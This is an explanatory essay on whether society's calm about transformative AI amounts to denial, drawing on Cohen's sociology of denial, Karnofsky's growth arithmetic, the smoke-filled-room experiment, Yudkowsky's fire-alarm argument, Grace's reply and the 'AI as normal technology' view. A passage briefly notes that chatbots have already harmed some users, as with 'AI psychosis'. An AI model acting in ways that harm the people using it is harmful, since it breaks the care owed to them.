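# Complacency about transformative AI: is carrying on as normal a form of denial?

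## What the charge of complacency says

The charge of complacency is that society is doing far less about artificial intelligence than the evidence warrants, and that this is a failure rather than a reasonable judgement. AI researchers, essayists and the heads of some AI companies make the charge, usually against the public, the press or governments. Their opponents think calm is sensible, either because AI is changing the world gradually or because companies and commentators have exaggerated the danger. The dispute is older than ChatGPT. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looked for their causes and proposed ways to reduce them, at least among AI researchers.

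Most versions of the charge respond to a contrast between two groups. Most people find AI modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while many of those who build it worry that it could badly damage or destroy humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described this contrast in September 2026, in the week when a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a round of public warnings. Its example of the first group is a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment, uses AI to look things up and tidy emails, and cannot see what the fuss is about. Its example of the second is a data scientist at Anthropic who watches the models improve all day and spends the evenings discussing with similar people whether AI will cure cancer or kill everyone. Part of the difference is access, since the large labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them. The manager may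 be judging the publicly available product quite accurately.

People worried about AI usually call the change they have in mind "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined the term in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept taking this to mean something smaller. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blamed common talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", and charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show the intended scale. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. Open Philanthropy put the chance of AI on that scale by 2036 at 10 per cent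 or more.

Muehlhauser added that by 1810 the industrial revolution may already have been all but certain to run its course, although most of its effects still lay ahead. AI could likewise determine the future well before its effects appear in wages or output. If so, ordinary economic statistics are weak evidence against transformative AI. This also makes forecasts of transformative AI harder to refute, which should concern the people who make them.

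Another term, normalcy bias, comes from disaster research. It is the tendency to expect things to go on as they have, even after signs that they will not. People who receive an evacuation order often doubt it at first and ask around before they move. Disaster researchers also describe the opposite mistake, in which planners underestimate how well people will cope. Normalcy bias is therefore one of several forecasting errors, and someone who expects continuity has it only if the signs really do point to change.

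### Three kinds of denial

"Denial" has a more exact meaning in sociology than in most articles about AI. In *States of Denial*, Stanley Cohen (2001) studied how people and governments react to knowledge of atrocities and suffering, and sorted denials by what a person denies.

In literal denial, a person rejects the fact itself, for example by saying that there was no massacre. The nearest equivalent for AI is the claim that the technology has stopped improving. Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, attacked that claim in late 2025 in *The rise of AI denialism*, an essay for Big Think. He pointed to the jump in capabilities that Google's Gemini 3 had made in November. He explained the popular belief in a stall as the first stage of grief, a reaction to the prospect that humans will lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines.

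In interpretive denial, a person accepts a fact but gives it a harmless meaning. Cohen's examples include officials who call forced expulsion a "transfer of populations". Someone might likewise accept that AI is attracting a great deal of money and many customers, but see this as one more technology bubble. Rosenberg also answered that reading in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, citing surveys of business. McKinsey found that 20 per cent of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI. Deloitte found that 85 per cent raised their AI investment in 2025 and that 91 per cent planned to raise it again in 2026. The Deloitte figures are weaker evidence than he wants, because investment also rises in a bubble.

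A person in implicatory denial accepts a fact and its meaning but does nothing that would ordinarily follow from them. Brad Littlejohn described something very similar in 2025, after attending two dinner discussions on AI in one week. At each, the speaker invited as the optimist dismissed the risk of extinction but seemed to accept that AI would soon put many recent graduates out of work, worsen the harm screens do to children, and concentrate income and power in a small elite. Both still concluded that society must simply keep innovating. Littlejohn also finds the extinction scenarios implausible, so his version of the charge does not depend on them.

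Cohen qualified his scheme in ways that writers on AI tend to leave out. A denial can be true, because governments and individuals sometimes say that nothing happened when nothing did, and the only useful response then is to check. Calling a person's "I didn't know" a denial also presupposes that the person did know, at some level. Cohen calls this the denial paradox, and it counts against applying the word to Axios's manager, who has never seen what the data scientist sees. On his account, even implicatory denial may be justified when the bystander can do nothing useful. It is a different matter when someone knows what to do, has the means and runs no risk by acting.

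The word has since gained a looser use. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American talk about AI by whether speakers think the technology is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to develop and spread. She uses "AI Denial" for the view that AI is harmful, works badly and will improve slowly, and "AI Normalcy" for the milder view that it is moderately effective, neutral or somewhat good, and slow to change society. Both labels describe opinions, not the psychology of the people who hold them. She objects that Normalcy risks "fomenting complacency" by leading the public and policymakers to overestimate the time they have to prepare, an effect a writer could have while arguing in good faith.

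### The premises, and who rejects them

People who make the charge seldom lay it out as an argument. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. There is good evidence that AI will change the world very greatly, and soon.
2. Society's response is far too small for a change of that size.
3. The gap has some cause other than people weighing the evidence and finding it weak.
4. People and governments could act in ways that would make the outcome better.
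5. So carrying on as normal is a failure.

Gradualists reject premise 1. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, because institutions and habits change more slowly than models do. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known version of this view in 2025. In May 2026, Thompson observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that much of the evidence seemed to fit it, since American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. As evidence against gradualism, Morris cites AI solutions to long-open problems in mathematics and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model after it found many critical security flaws. She also notes that the leading labs openly pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better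 AI.

The word "good" in premise 1 can be read weakly, because the charge does not need transformative AI to be likely. A one-in-ten chance of an industrial revolution compressed into a few years would justify a lot of preparation, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn. To defeat the premise, a gradualist therefore has to show either that fast change is so improbable that the present level of effort is about right, or that the useful preparations are the same whether change comes quickly or slowly.

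Premise 2 gets the most rhetoric and the least direct opposition. Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, writes that "we're sleepwalking through the most important shift of our lifetimes". *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policymakers do not prepare for a world in which the predictions of the leading AI executives are even remotely possible. One of those executives, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that it is "deeply unclear" whether our institutions have the maturity to handle such power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). Amodei also objects to "doomerism", so those who make the charge of complacency do not always make the darkest forecasts. But whether a response is too small depends on what change one expects. Someone who expects the change to take forty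 years could see little wrong with how the same legislatures are responding.

Those who call the alarm hype reject both premise 1 and premise 3. They deny that the evidence shows what the companies say it shows, and that their own resistance is a way of avoiding it. The linguist Emily Bender, replying to Rosenberg in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, wrote that opponents of AI are "actively fighting" and refuse to accept the boosters' premise. This seems right about premise 3, since a person who writes books and newsletters against a technology is hardly ignoring it. Bender may still be wrong about how well AI works, and Morris argues that she is, but being wrong about something after paying it long attention is a different failing from complacency.

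Richard Stevens makes a related complaint in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026). He argues that Rosenberg starts with denialism, the rejection of established facts, and then shifts to denial, a common reaction to frightening news. According to Stevens, this lets Rosenberg diagnose his opponents instead of answering them. Stevens does allow that real denialism could exist, and his examples are views most critics do not hold: that AI does not exist, that nobody uses language models, and that AI systems never improve.

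The charge can also be made against gradualists. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing the wish. That may be right, but a comforting view can also be correct, so oliviahelens also argues with the essay on its merits. Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, is blunter and finds denialism in "a depressingly large share" of press coverage, starting with articles that dismiss chatbots as incompetent. The accusation fits these articles better, since a reporter can test a chatbot in an afternoon.

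Premise 3 does not require denial. Ignorance would also satisfy it, as with Axios's manager. So would normalcy bias, the difficulty people have in extrapolating exponential growth (which Morris mentions), or pluralistic ignorance, in which people worry privately but stay calm in public, and each takes the others' calm as reassurance. These causes have different remedies. Better information might help the manager, but it would not help the optimists at Littlejohn's dinners, who already had it.

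The remaining opponents reject premise 4. They may grant that the change is coming and that the response is feeble, but they see nothing useful to do. Some support for this position comes from people who make the charge. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a passage of Amodei's January essay describing a "trap" in which civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain AI at all because trillions of dollars a year are at stake. Axios reports that ordinary people who hear a company warn about its own product ask why it is racing to build it. Littlejohn replies to the fatalists that AI will advance one way or another, but that society still has a great deal of say over how people use it, and that the point of naming a danger early is to make it less severe. If he is wrong, inaction may be sad without being a failure, and Cohen's allowance for the helpless bystander applies.

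### Telling denial from reasonable calm

From outside, a person who has weighed the evidence and relaxed looks much like one who has refused to think about it. Cohen likewise observes that silence in the face of suffering may or may not come from indifference. Asking people about their motives will not help much, and Stevens rightly objects to guessing at them.

It is more useful to ask whether the person can say what would change their mind, and whether they changed it when something of that kind happened. Someone who believed in late 2025 that AI progress had stalled might have said they would reconsider if a model could do valuable work that earlier models could not. By June 2026 Morris could list a score of 87.6 per cent on SWE-Bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software, as well as the results in mathematics and the security flaws that Mythos found. If the person then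 gave up the belief, they had made an honest mistake. Someone who replied that none of this was real progress, and had never said what would be, is much closer to what Cohen describes.

The same questions apply to people who are alarmed. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives recursive self-improvement a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Because that forecast has a date, a miss would be evidence against it, though weak evidence at 60 per cent. Someone who pushes back the date of a predicted catastrophe each year without losing confidence fails the test as badly as a sceptic whom no evidence would move. Anyone who uses Muehlhauser's point about 1810 to argue that the decisive change may not show up in the statistics should say where else it would show up. Gradualists can name the rate of economic growth or job loss at which they would concede.

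The test can miss implicatory denial, which involves no false belief. A person guilty of it may update on every new result and still do nothing. For such a person, the questions have to be which event would lead them to act, and whether they acted when it came. One can put these questions to a minister or a newspaper editor, but a society has no single mind to change, so applying them to "the public" means looking at what many people and institutions did after particular pieces of news.

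### Karnofsky's argument that "business as usual" is a strange forecast

Some people defend calm without taking any view about AI. They argue that the world has gone on in roughly the same way for as long as anyone can remember, so the natural forecast is more of the same, and anyone who predicts an upheaval carries the burden of proof. Karnofsky attacks this starting point in *This Can't Go On* (2021), calling it the "Business As Usual" headspace. People in this headspace assume that the world economy grows by a few per cent a year, that life changes noticeably from decade to decade, and that they can usually take a few extra years to adapt.

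His argument is arithmetic. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, so that it doubles about every 35 years, and suppose this lasts for another 8,200 years. Each year multiplies the economy by 1.02. The logarithm of 1.02 to base 10 is about 0.0086, and 8,200 times 0.0086 is about 70.5. So

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in the galaxy. A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² suns, at about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms each. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms, gives about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, which errs on the high side because hydrogen is the lightest element. He rounds this up to 10⁷⁰. Even at the speed of light, nobody could get far beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years, so an economy that kept growing at 2 per cent would have to contain about three of today's world economies for every atom within reach.

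The obvious objection is that value can grow without using more matter, since a better song takes no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky (2021), in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, replies by granting almost absurdly generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, that a person could live a whole year of such seconds, and that there is one such person for every atom in the galaxy. By his figures, growth of 2 per cent a year would reach even that total in about 9,150 years, and would then have to continue beyond it. (He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by little more than a century.) Karnofsky concedes that he never meant this as a mathematical proof, but he asks what positive reason there is to expect a trend only a couple of centuries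 old to last for another hundred centuries.

If steady growth must end, it can end in stagnation, collapse, or an explosion, where growth speeds up until it reaches its limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years. Karnofsky compares the present to a plane accelerating down a runway while the passengers discuss how to arrange their seatbelts, having mistaken a brief and unusual stage of the journey for the normal state of affairs.

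None of this shows that the change will come soon. Some readers told Karnofsky that the subject could wait a few thousand years. He replied in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that the long view matters because far more people will live in the future than are alive now, and because picturing the whole of history makes present arrangements feel less solid. Those are reasons to take strange forecasts seriously, but they don't show when the change will happen. Stagnation might also arrive so gradually that nobody would need to prepare for it in a hurry.

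Karnofsky argues for an earlier date from the pattern of past economic growth, which has accelerated over thousands of years. A curve that David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted to the record reaches infinity this century, though Karnofsky acknowledges that researchers dispute whether it is the right kind of curve. Recent figures do not obviously support the argument. Karnofsky found that American growth was 2.5 per cent a year for 2000 to 2020, 2.2 per cent for 2010 to 2020 and 2.05 per cent for 2015 to 2020. This is a slight slowing, though the pandemic reduced growth in the last year of all three periods.

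If steady growth were equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending within a given twenty-year period would be about 0.24 per cent. Open Philanthropy's estimate for transformative AI in the twenty years to 2036 was at least 10 per cent, some forty times as much. The two events are not quite the same, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much more support premise 1 needs. Karnofsky's arithmetic removes the presumption that things will stay as they are, but the higher estimate has to rest on other evidence, mostly about AI.

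## The fire alarm argument and the smoke-filled room experiment

Karnofsky's argument is about what people ought to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, asked why people who half expect a great change still put off acting on it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that many of them are waiting for a clear signal that will not come in time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Much of the essay's force comes from the smoke-filled room experiment, which two psychologists ran.

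### The experiment

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in questionnaires in a room and piped in smoke through a vent. Some students sat alone, some in groups of three, and some with two actors whom the researchers had told to ignore the smoke. Of those alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. In the groups of three, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups (38 per cent), although it grew thick enough to make them cough. Of those who sat with the actors, 10 per cent reported it.

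Three people ought to do better than one. If each had kept the 75 per cent chance of a person alone, and acted independently, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent

of groups. To arrive at 38 per cent instead, each member's chance has to fall to about 15 per cent. Eight groups are too few to fix the figure precisely, but the gap is much too wide to be luck.

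Yudkowsky attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance. Each student feels uneasy but doesn't want to look panicky about something that may be harmless, so he keeps a calm face and glances at the other two, who are doing the same. All three are reassured by how calm the others look, and they stay in their chairs.

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), a reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts points out that Latané and Darley leaned towards a slightly different explanation, in which people with relaxed companions fail to see the smoke as dangerous. The students' reports fit this. Those who stayed said they had decided that it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

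The difference matters when one applies the experiment to AI. People who hide a fear might admit to it in a confidential survey. But if other people's calm has changed what they believe, they will sincerely say that they are not worried. Critics would then find it hard to accuse them of denial in Cohen's sense, since they do not know the thing they are supposed to be denying.

People in a group can also be less likely to act even when they can't see one another. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes "diffusion of responsibility", in which each person feels less obliged to act because they assume someone else will. In another experiment by the same two psychologists, which Grace cites, people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. Those who thought only they could hear it were much more likely to help than those who thought four others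 could hear it too, and on average they reacted in less than a third of the time. The second group couldn't see anyone else looking calm, and no one was watching them. People who leave AI to the experts or the government may also feel less obliged to act because they assume others will, without being secretly afraid.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

A fire alarm is rather weak evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that something was burning, and he thinks smoke coming from under a door is a better sign. Yet people leave when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke. He explains that the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

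He suggests a way for readers to check whether they are in the same position. You might give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a certain number of years and feel that this is too uncertain to act on. If acting would feel much easier once everyone on Earth gave it the same chance and agreed on what to do, your doubts about the date can't be what is holding you back, because the date would be just as uncertain. The test is imperfect, since many precautions also work better when everybody takes them.

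The essay then argues against waiting. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He adds that even insiders have been bad at foreseeing inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky grants that other people have said "decades away" and been right, so the examples show that such statements carry little information, not that AGI is close.

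People outside the leading project are even less able to foresee an invention, because it arrives when the best-informed people can make it, whatever everyone else believes. Asking working researchers how hard they find their jobs doesn't help much either, because their tools keep improving. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter to fill in the number of years in the claim that one graduate student could now do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks that many years earlier. The most common answer was five.

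Yudkowsky's last argument is that confident forecasts of a distant AGI do not come from any real model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that people who couldn't say what was impossible in two years had no grounds for being sure about ten.

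This conclusion seems hasty. He had asked the panel for the exact limit of what was possible, and people can be unsure where a limit lies while being sure that something is well beyond it. Someone who can't name the lightest weight they would fail to lift still knows they can't lift a car. The story does suggest that the panel had not thought much about the next few years before reassuring the audience about the more distant future.

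Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 44 years. Those asked when all occupations could be automated gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky thinks people produce such numbers when they have no way to estimate but some sense of what they are supposed to say. Readers who commented on his essay offered a more mundane explanation. Respondents to the second version had already given dates for several particular jobs, and may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later than any of them.

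There may still be signs that AGI is close, but Yudkowsky claims that people will always be able to argue about them. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had supposed. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, impressed him more because its methods were more general, but he accepted that anyone could say the same about Go. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory explainer, adds the Turing test, making art and driving cars to the feats once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has now managed all of them, and none was widely taken as a sign that AGI was imminent.

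Yudkowsky got the order of events wrong in one of his examples. He wrote that leading researchers would accept AGI as imminent once an AI seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and he treated this as equivalent to already having AGI. Fluent chatbots arrived before AGI, and a reader later asked under the essay whether ChatGPT therefore counted as AGI. This outcome somewhat supports his larger point, since an AI passed another milestone and people kept arguing about what it meant.

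### Later research on bystanders

The smoke experiment is more than half a century old, and Yudkowsky qualified it with a "maybe" because so many findings in psychology had failed to replicate. The general effect has held up. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by a modest 0.35 standard deviations on average. By a standard conversion, the fall from 75 to 10 per cent in the smoke-filled room is about 1.8 standard deviations, or five times as much, so the famous figures come from an extreme case.

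Fischer and colleagues also found that the bystander effect weakened when people thought the situation dangerous. In one of Fischer's earlier experiments, as the British Psychological Society reported it, participants saw a man start to become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, against 6 per cent of those who had another person with them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Fischer and colleagues favour the explanation that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which agitates them and makes them more likely to help.

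This partly supports Yudkowsky's argument and partly weakens it. The presence of others discourages action most when the signs are ambiguous, and the signs of danger from AI have been ambiguous. But when the large man became violent, the danger was plain enough that people acted without an alarm to give them permission. We would expect the same if AI became dangerous in an equally plain way. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his forecast that the signs will stay arguable until very near the end.

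The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors playing passive ones, which is a reason to put less weight on the 10 per cent figure. Grace gives another reason, which is that a student whose two companions both seem untroubled has some grounds to think they know something.

*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined real quarrels and fights in 219 clips from street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9 per cent of the clips, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, held an aggressor back or looked after a victim. Each additional bystander was associated with about 10 per cent higher odds that somebody would step in. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts* lists the limits that the researchers acknowledged. Their definition of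 intervening was broad enough to include a calming touch, the cameras covered nightlife districts where some bystanders had probably been drinking, and a correlation cannot show that larger crowds cause more help.

These results are consistent with the bystander effect, which concerns each person's chance of helping. The average clip showed about sixteen bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened. Most people did nothing, but the victim got help because a few were enough. A street fight is also much easier to recognise as an emergency than odd-looking smoke, so pluralistic ignorance is less likely.

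For AI, it matters a great deal whether a few people responding is enough. In the smoke-filled room, one student would have solved the problem by getting up and telling someone. By that standard, people have already responded to AI, with many warnings in books, open letters and the essay itself. Those who make the charge of complacency want governments and large numbers of people to act together, which is harder, and neither the smoke experiment nor the street-camera research measured that.

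### Grace's reply

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She accepts that people act less on risks when others are watching, and she doesn't predict an alarm for AGI. But she objects that people seldom escape danger because of such alarms, even in a fire.

Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm added. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, and the person surrounded by actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then moved very quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where witnesses and an evacuation expert said that customers had wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and the alarms. Some of this evidence is thin, as Grace says, and the rerun was never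 written up. But it is enough to cast doubt on the idea that an alarm creates common knowledge. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, they can't infer from an alarm that everyone will think it sensible to leave.

Grace thinks that when alarms work, they do so in several more ordinary ways. They wake people and make a noise that nobody wants to sit through. In schools and dormitories, they also bring in an authority that will object if people stay, enforcing a rule written calmly by someone with no fear to be embarrassed about. An alarm can also give a cautious person evidence to cite besides his own fear. Evidence of this kind already exists about AI risk. Grace's example is the survey she and her colleagues published in 2017, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5 per cent.

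She thinks people are usually moved by a gradual exchange. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and agrees, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried as the answers come in. She thinks this also happens on a larger scale. Concern about recombinant DNA experiments began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition from colleagues, until it led to the Asilomar conference. Similarly, a few people worried about the ozone layer, then in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis, and a round of bans followed. She doesn't know of a single moment in either case that made worry respectable for everyone.

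Grace also doubts that fear of looking frightened fully explains inaction. People find it hard to wear a cape in public, correct a professor's equation in front of a class, or be the first to dance, though none of these makes them look scared. She uses a friend's word, "groupstruck", for anyone whom the presence of others hampers in this way. One possible cause is that leaving a room looks like a bid for others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. To tell the explanations apart, she imagines saying, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." This should make leaving harder if the obstacle is shame about fear, since it admits the fear, but easier if the obstacle is the implied bid for leadership. Her intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

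Groups may not be the ones making the mistake. People may be too easily alarmed when they are alone, and company may calm them. The smoke in the experiment was harmless, so the students who sat through it were right that there was no fire, though perhaps not for good reasons.

She therefore advises people to say embarrassing worries aloud, so that the next person finds it easier, and to decide in advance what would make them act. *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a 2026 forum post by a software engineer, shows what a personal trigger can look like. The engineer had first considered declaring an emergency more than three years earlier, and the post gives three reasons for doing so now: the engineer's employer had said not to write any more code by hand, a developer had held back a model as too dangerous, and an AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. A personal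 trigger like this can get one person to act, but it doesn't assure others that it is safe to follow.

Grace is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, though less so than she first appears. She denies that people are stuck, but agrees with him that they are probably too slow. She says that the gradual exchange "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and in a footnote she suspects that the moment for acting together on AI will come too late.

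### Do people underestimate each other's worry?

Psychologists usually measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they think and what they believe others think. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can simulate the participants in psychology experiments, summarises the classic example, Prentice and Miller's 1993 research on drinking at Princeton. Students rated their own comfort with campus drinking and that of the average student on an 11-point scale. On average, they rated themselves lower, even though they were the students whose average they were guessing. Students who felt out of step with others over a ban on beer kegs were also less inclined to act and more alienated.

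The equivalent for AI would be to ask people how worried they are and how worried they think others are. Surveys that do this are hard to find, but *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports related evidence from a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others felt about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. If this holds widely, people wrongly think they are alone in their enthusiasm about AI, rather than in their worry. Somebody can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what its successors may do, so the finding doesn't rule out hidden worry, but it does make it risky to assume that a calm public is secretly afraid.

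People may also have little alarm to hide. Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign for the group ControlAI to brief politicians directly about extinction risk, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most members of the public and policymakers know nothing of AGI or the danger of extinction. Alfour complains that policy organisations nevertheless behave as though persuasion were the bottleneck, and so worry a great deal about seeming respectable. Unlike the subjects of the experiment, who could see the smoke, people who know nothing of the danger first have to be told about it.

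### What would count against the argument

Yudkowsky predicts that before a working AGI exists there will be no unmistakable sign "that everyone knows and agrees on". Read literally, this is almost impossible to refute, because people never all agree on anything and could always dispute whether a particular system was AGI. A fairer version would not require unanimity. He would be wrong if, while AI still could not do most of the work people are paid for, a single event led most leading AI researchers to say publicly that AGI was near, and within a year the American and Chinese governments both adopted burdensome precautions they had previously refused. This would hold even if some prominent people still disagreed.

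Yudkowsky also expects people's attitudes to stay much the same until close to the end, whereas Grace expects concern and action to rise in steps. His view fits a pattern in which worry jumps after each striking event but fades within months, leaving policy unchanged. If each event instead leaves more people willing to speak and more rules in force, Grace is right and the lack of a fire alarm matters much less.

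Yudkowsky also predicts that institutions that have badly mishandled early signs will not suddenly handle a later one well. He calls this the law of continued failure. A government that dismissed the subject and then responded competently to a warning would be a counterexample.

Pluralistic ignorance is the easiest part to test. If people keep quiet because they think they are alone in worrying, they should become more willing to speak and act once they learn how worried others are. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents how many people are worried, then compare the two halves' willingness to speak and act. If the figures made no difference, or if people had already guessed them correctly, something other than hidden worry would have to explain the calm.

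## "AI as Normal Technology" and the case that change will be gradual

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about how people respond to danger, but both think AI could become dangerous soon enough for a slow response to matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that change will come so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, even if the models improve very quickly.

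The word "normal" misleads people, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to matter on that scale. They reject the view of AI as a kind of separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, that will determine its own future. They think AI will become far more capable than it is now, but don't claim to know what will happen after that. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to foresee computers would have been useless.

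In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered confused readers in a guide on their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology. They were not telling people "nothing to see here, move along", because powerful technologies have social effects that nobody foresees. Chatbots had already produced some, such as AI companions and the harm to users that people call "AI psychosis". They thought nobody could predict the effects over the next three to five years, even if capabilities stopped improving. Anyone who cites them as a reason to ignore AI has misread them. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, welcomed the "normal technology" label partly because it would cause "constructive misinterpretation".

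### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Much of the argument consists of separating four things that people lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and in time society might adapt to software highly personalised for each user.

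Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor are least sure about the one on invention. Computing power is expensive, and AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor intend their main argument to hold even if invention speeds up without limit.

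Innovation takes longer because products have to work in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in harder conditions, and the data from those drives improved the technology. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Even where no lives are at stake, developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, because organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten.

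AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are serious. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind modern chatbots. To show why caution makes sense, the essay describes a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" in testing were ones that doctors had already spotted.

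Habits also change slowly. In August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market generative AI product, 40 per cent of American adults used the technology, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But most people used AI infrequently, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The economists who produced these figures estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This implies that people were about 25 per cent more productive in the hours when they used AI, and that the total gain was small because they used it for so few hours.

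The favourite precedent for gradual change is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little effect on the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants. The benefits came once they rearranged whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed hiring and training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes.

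"AI as Normal Technology" also doubts that AI could automate most of the economy all at once. When machines take over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. If AGI means a system that can do all economically valuable work, then what counts as AGI changes as that work changes.

### Test scores and useful products

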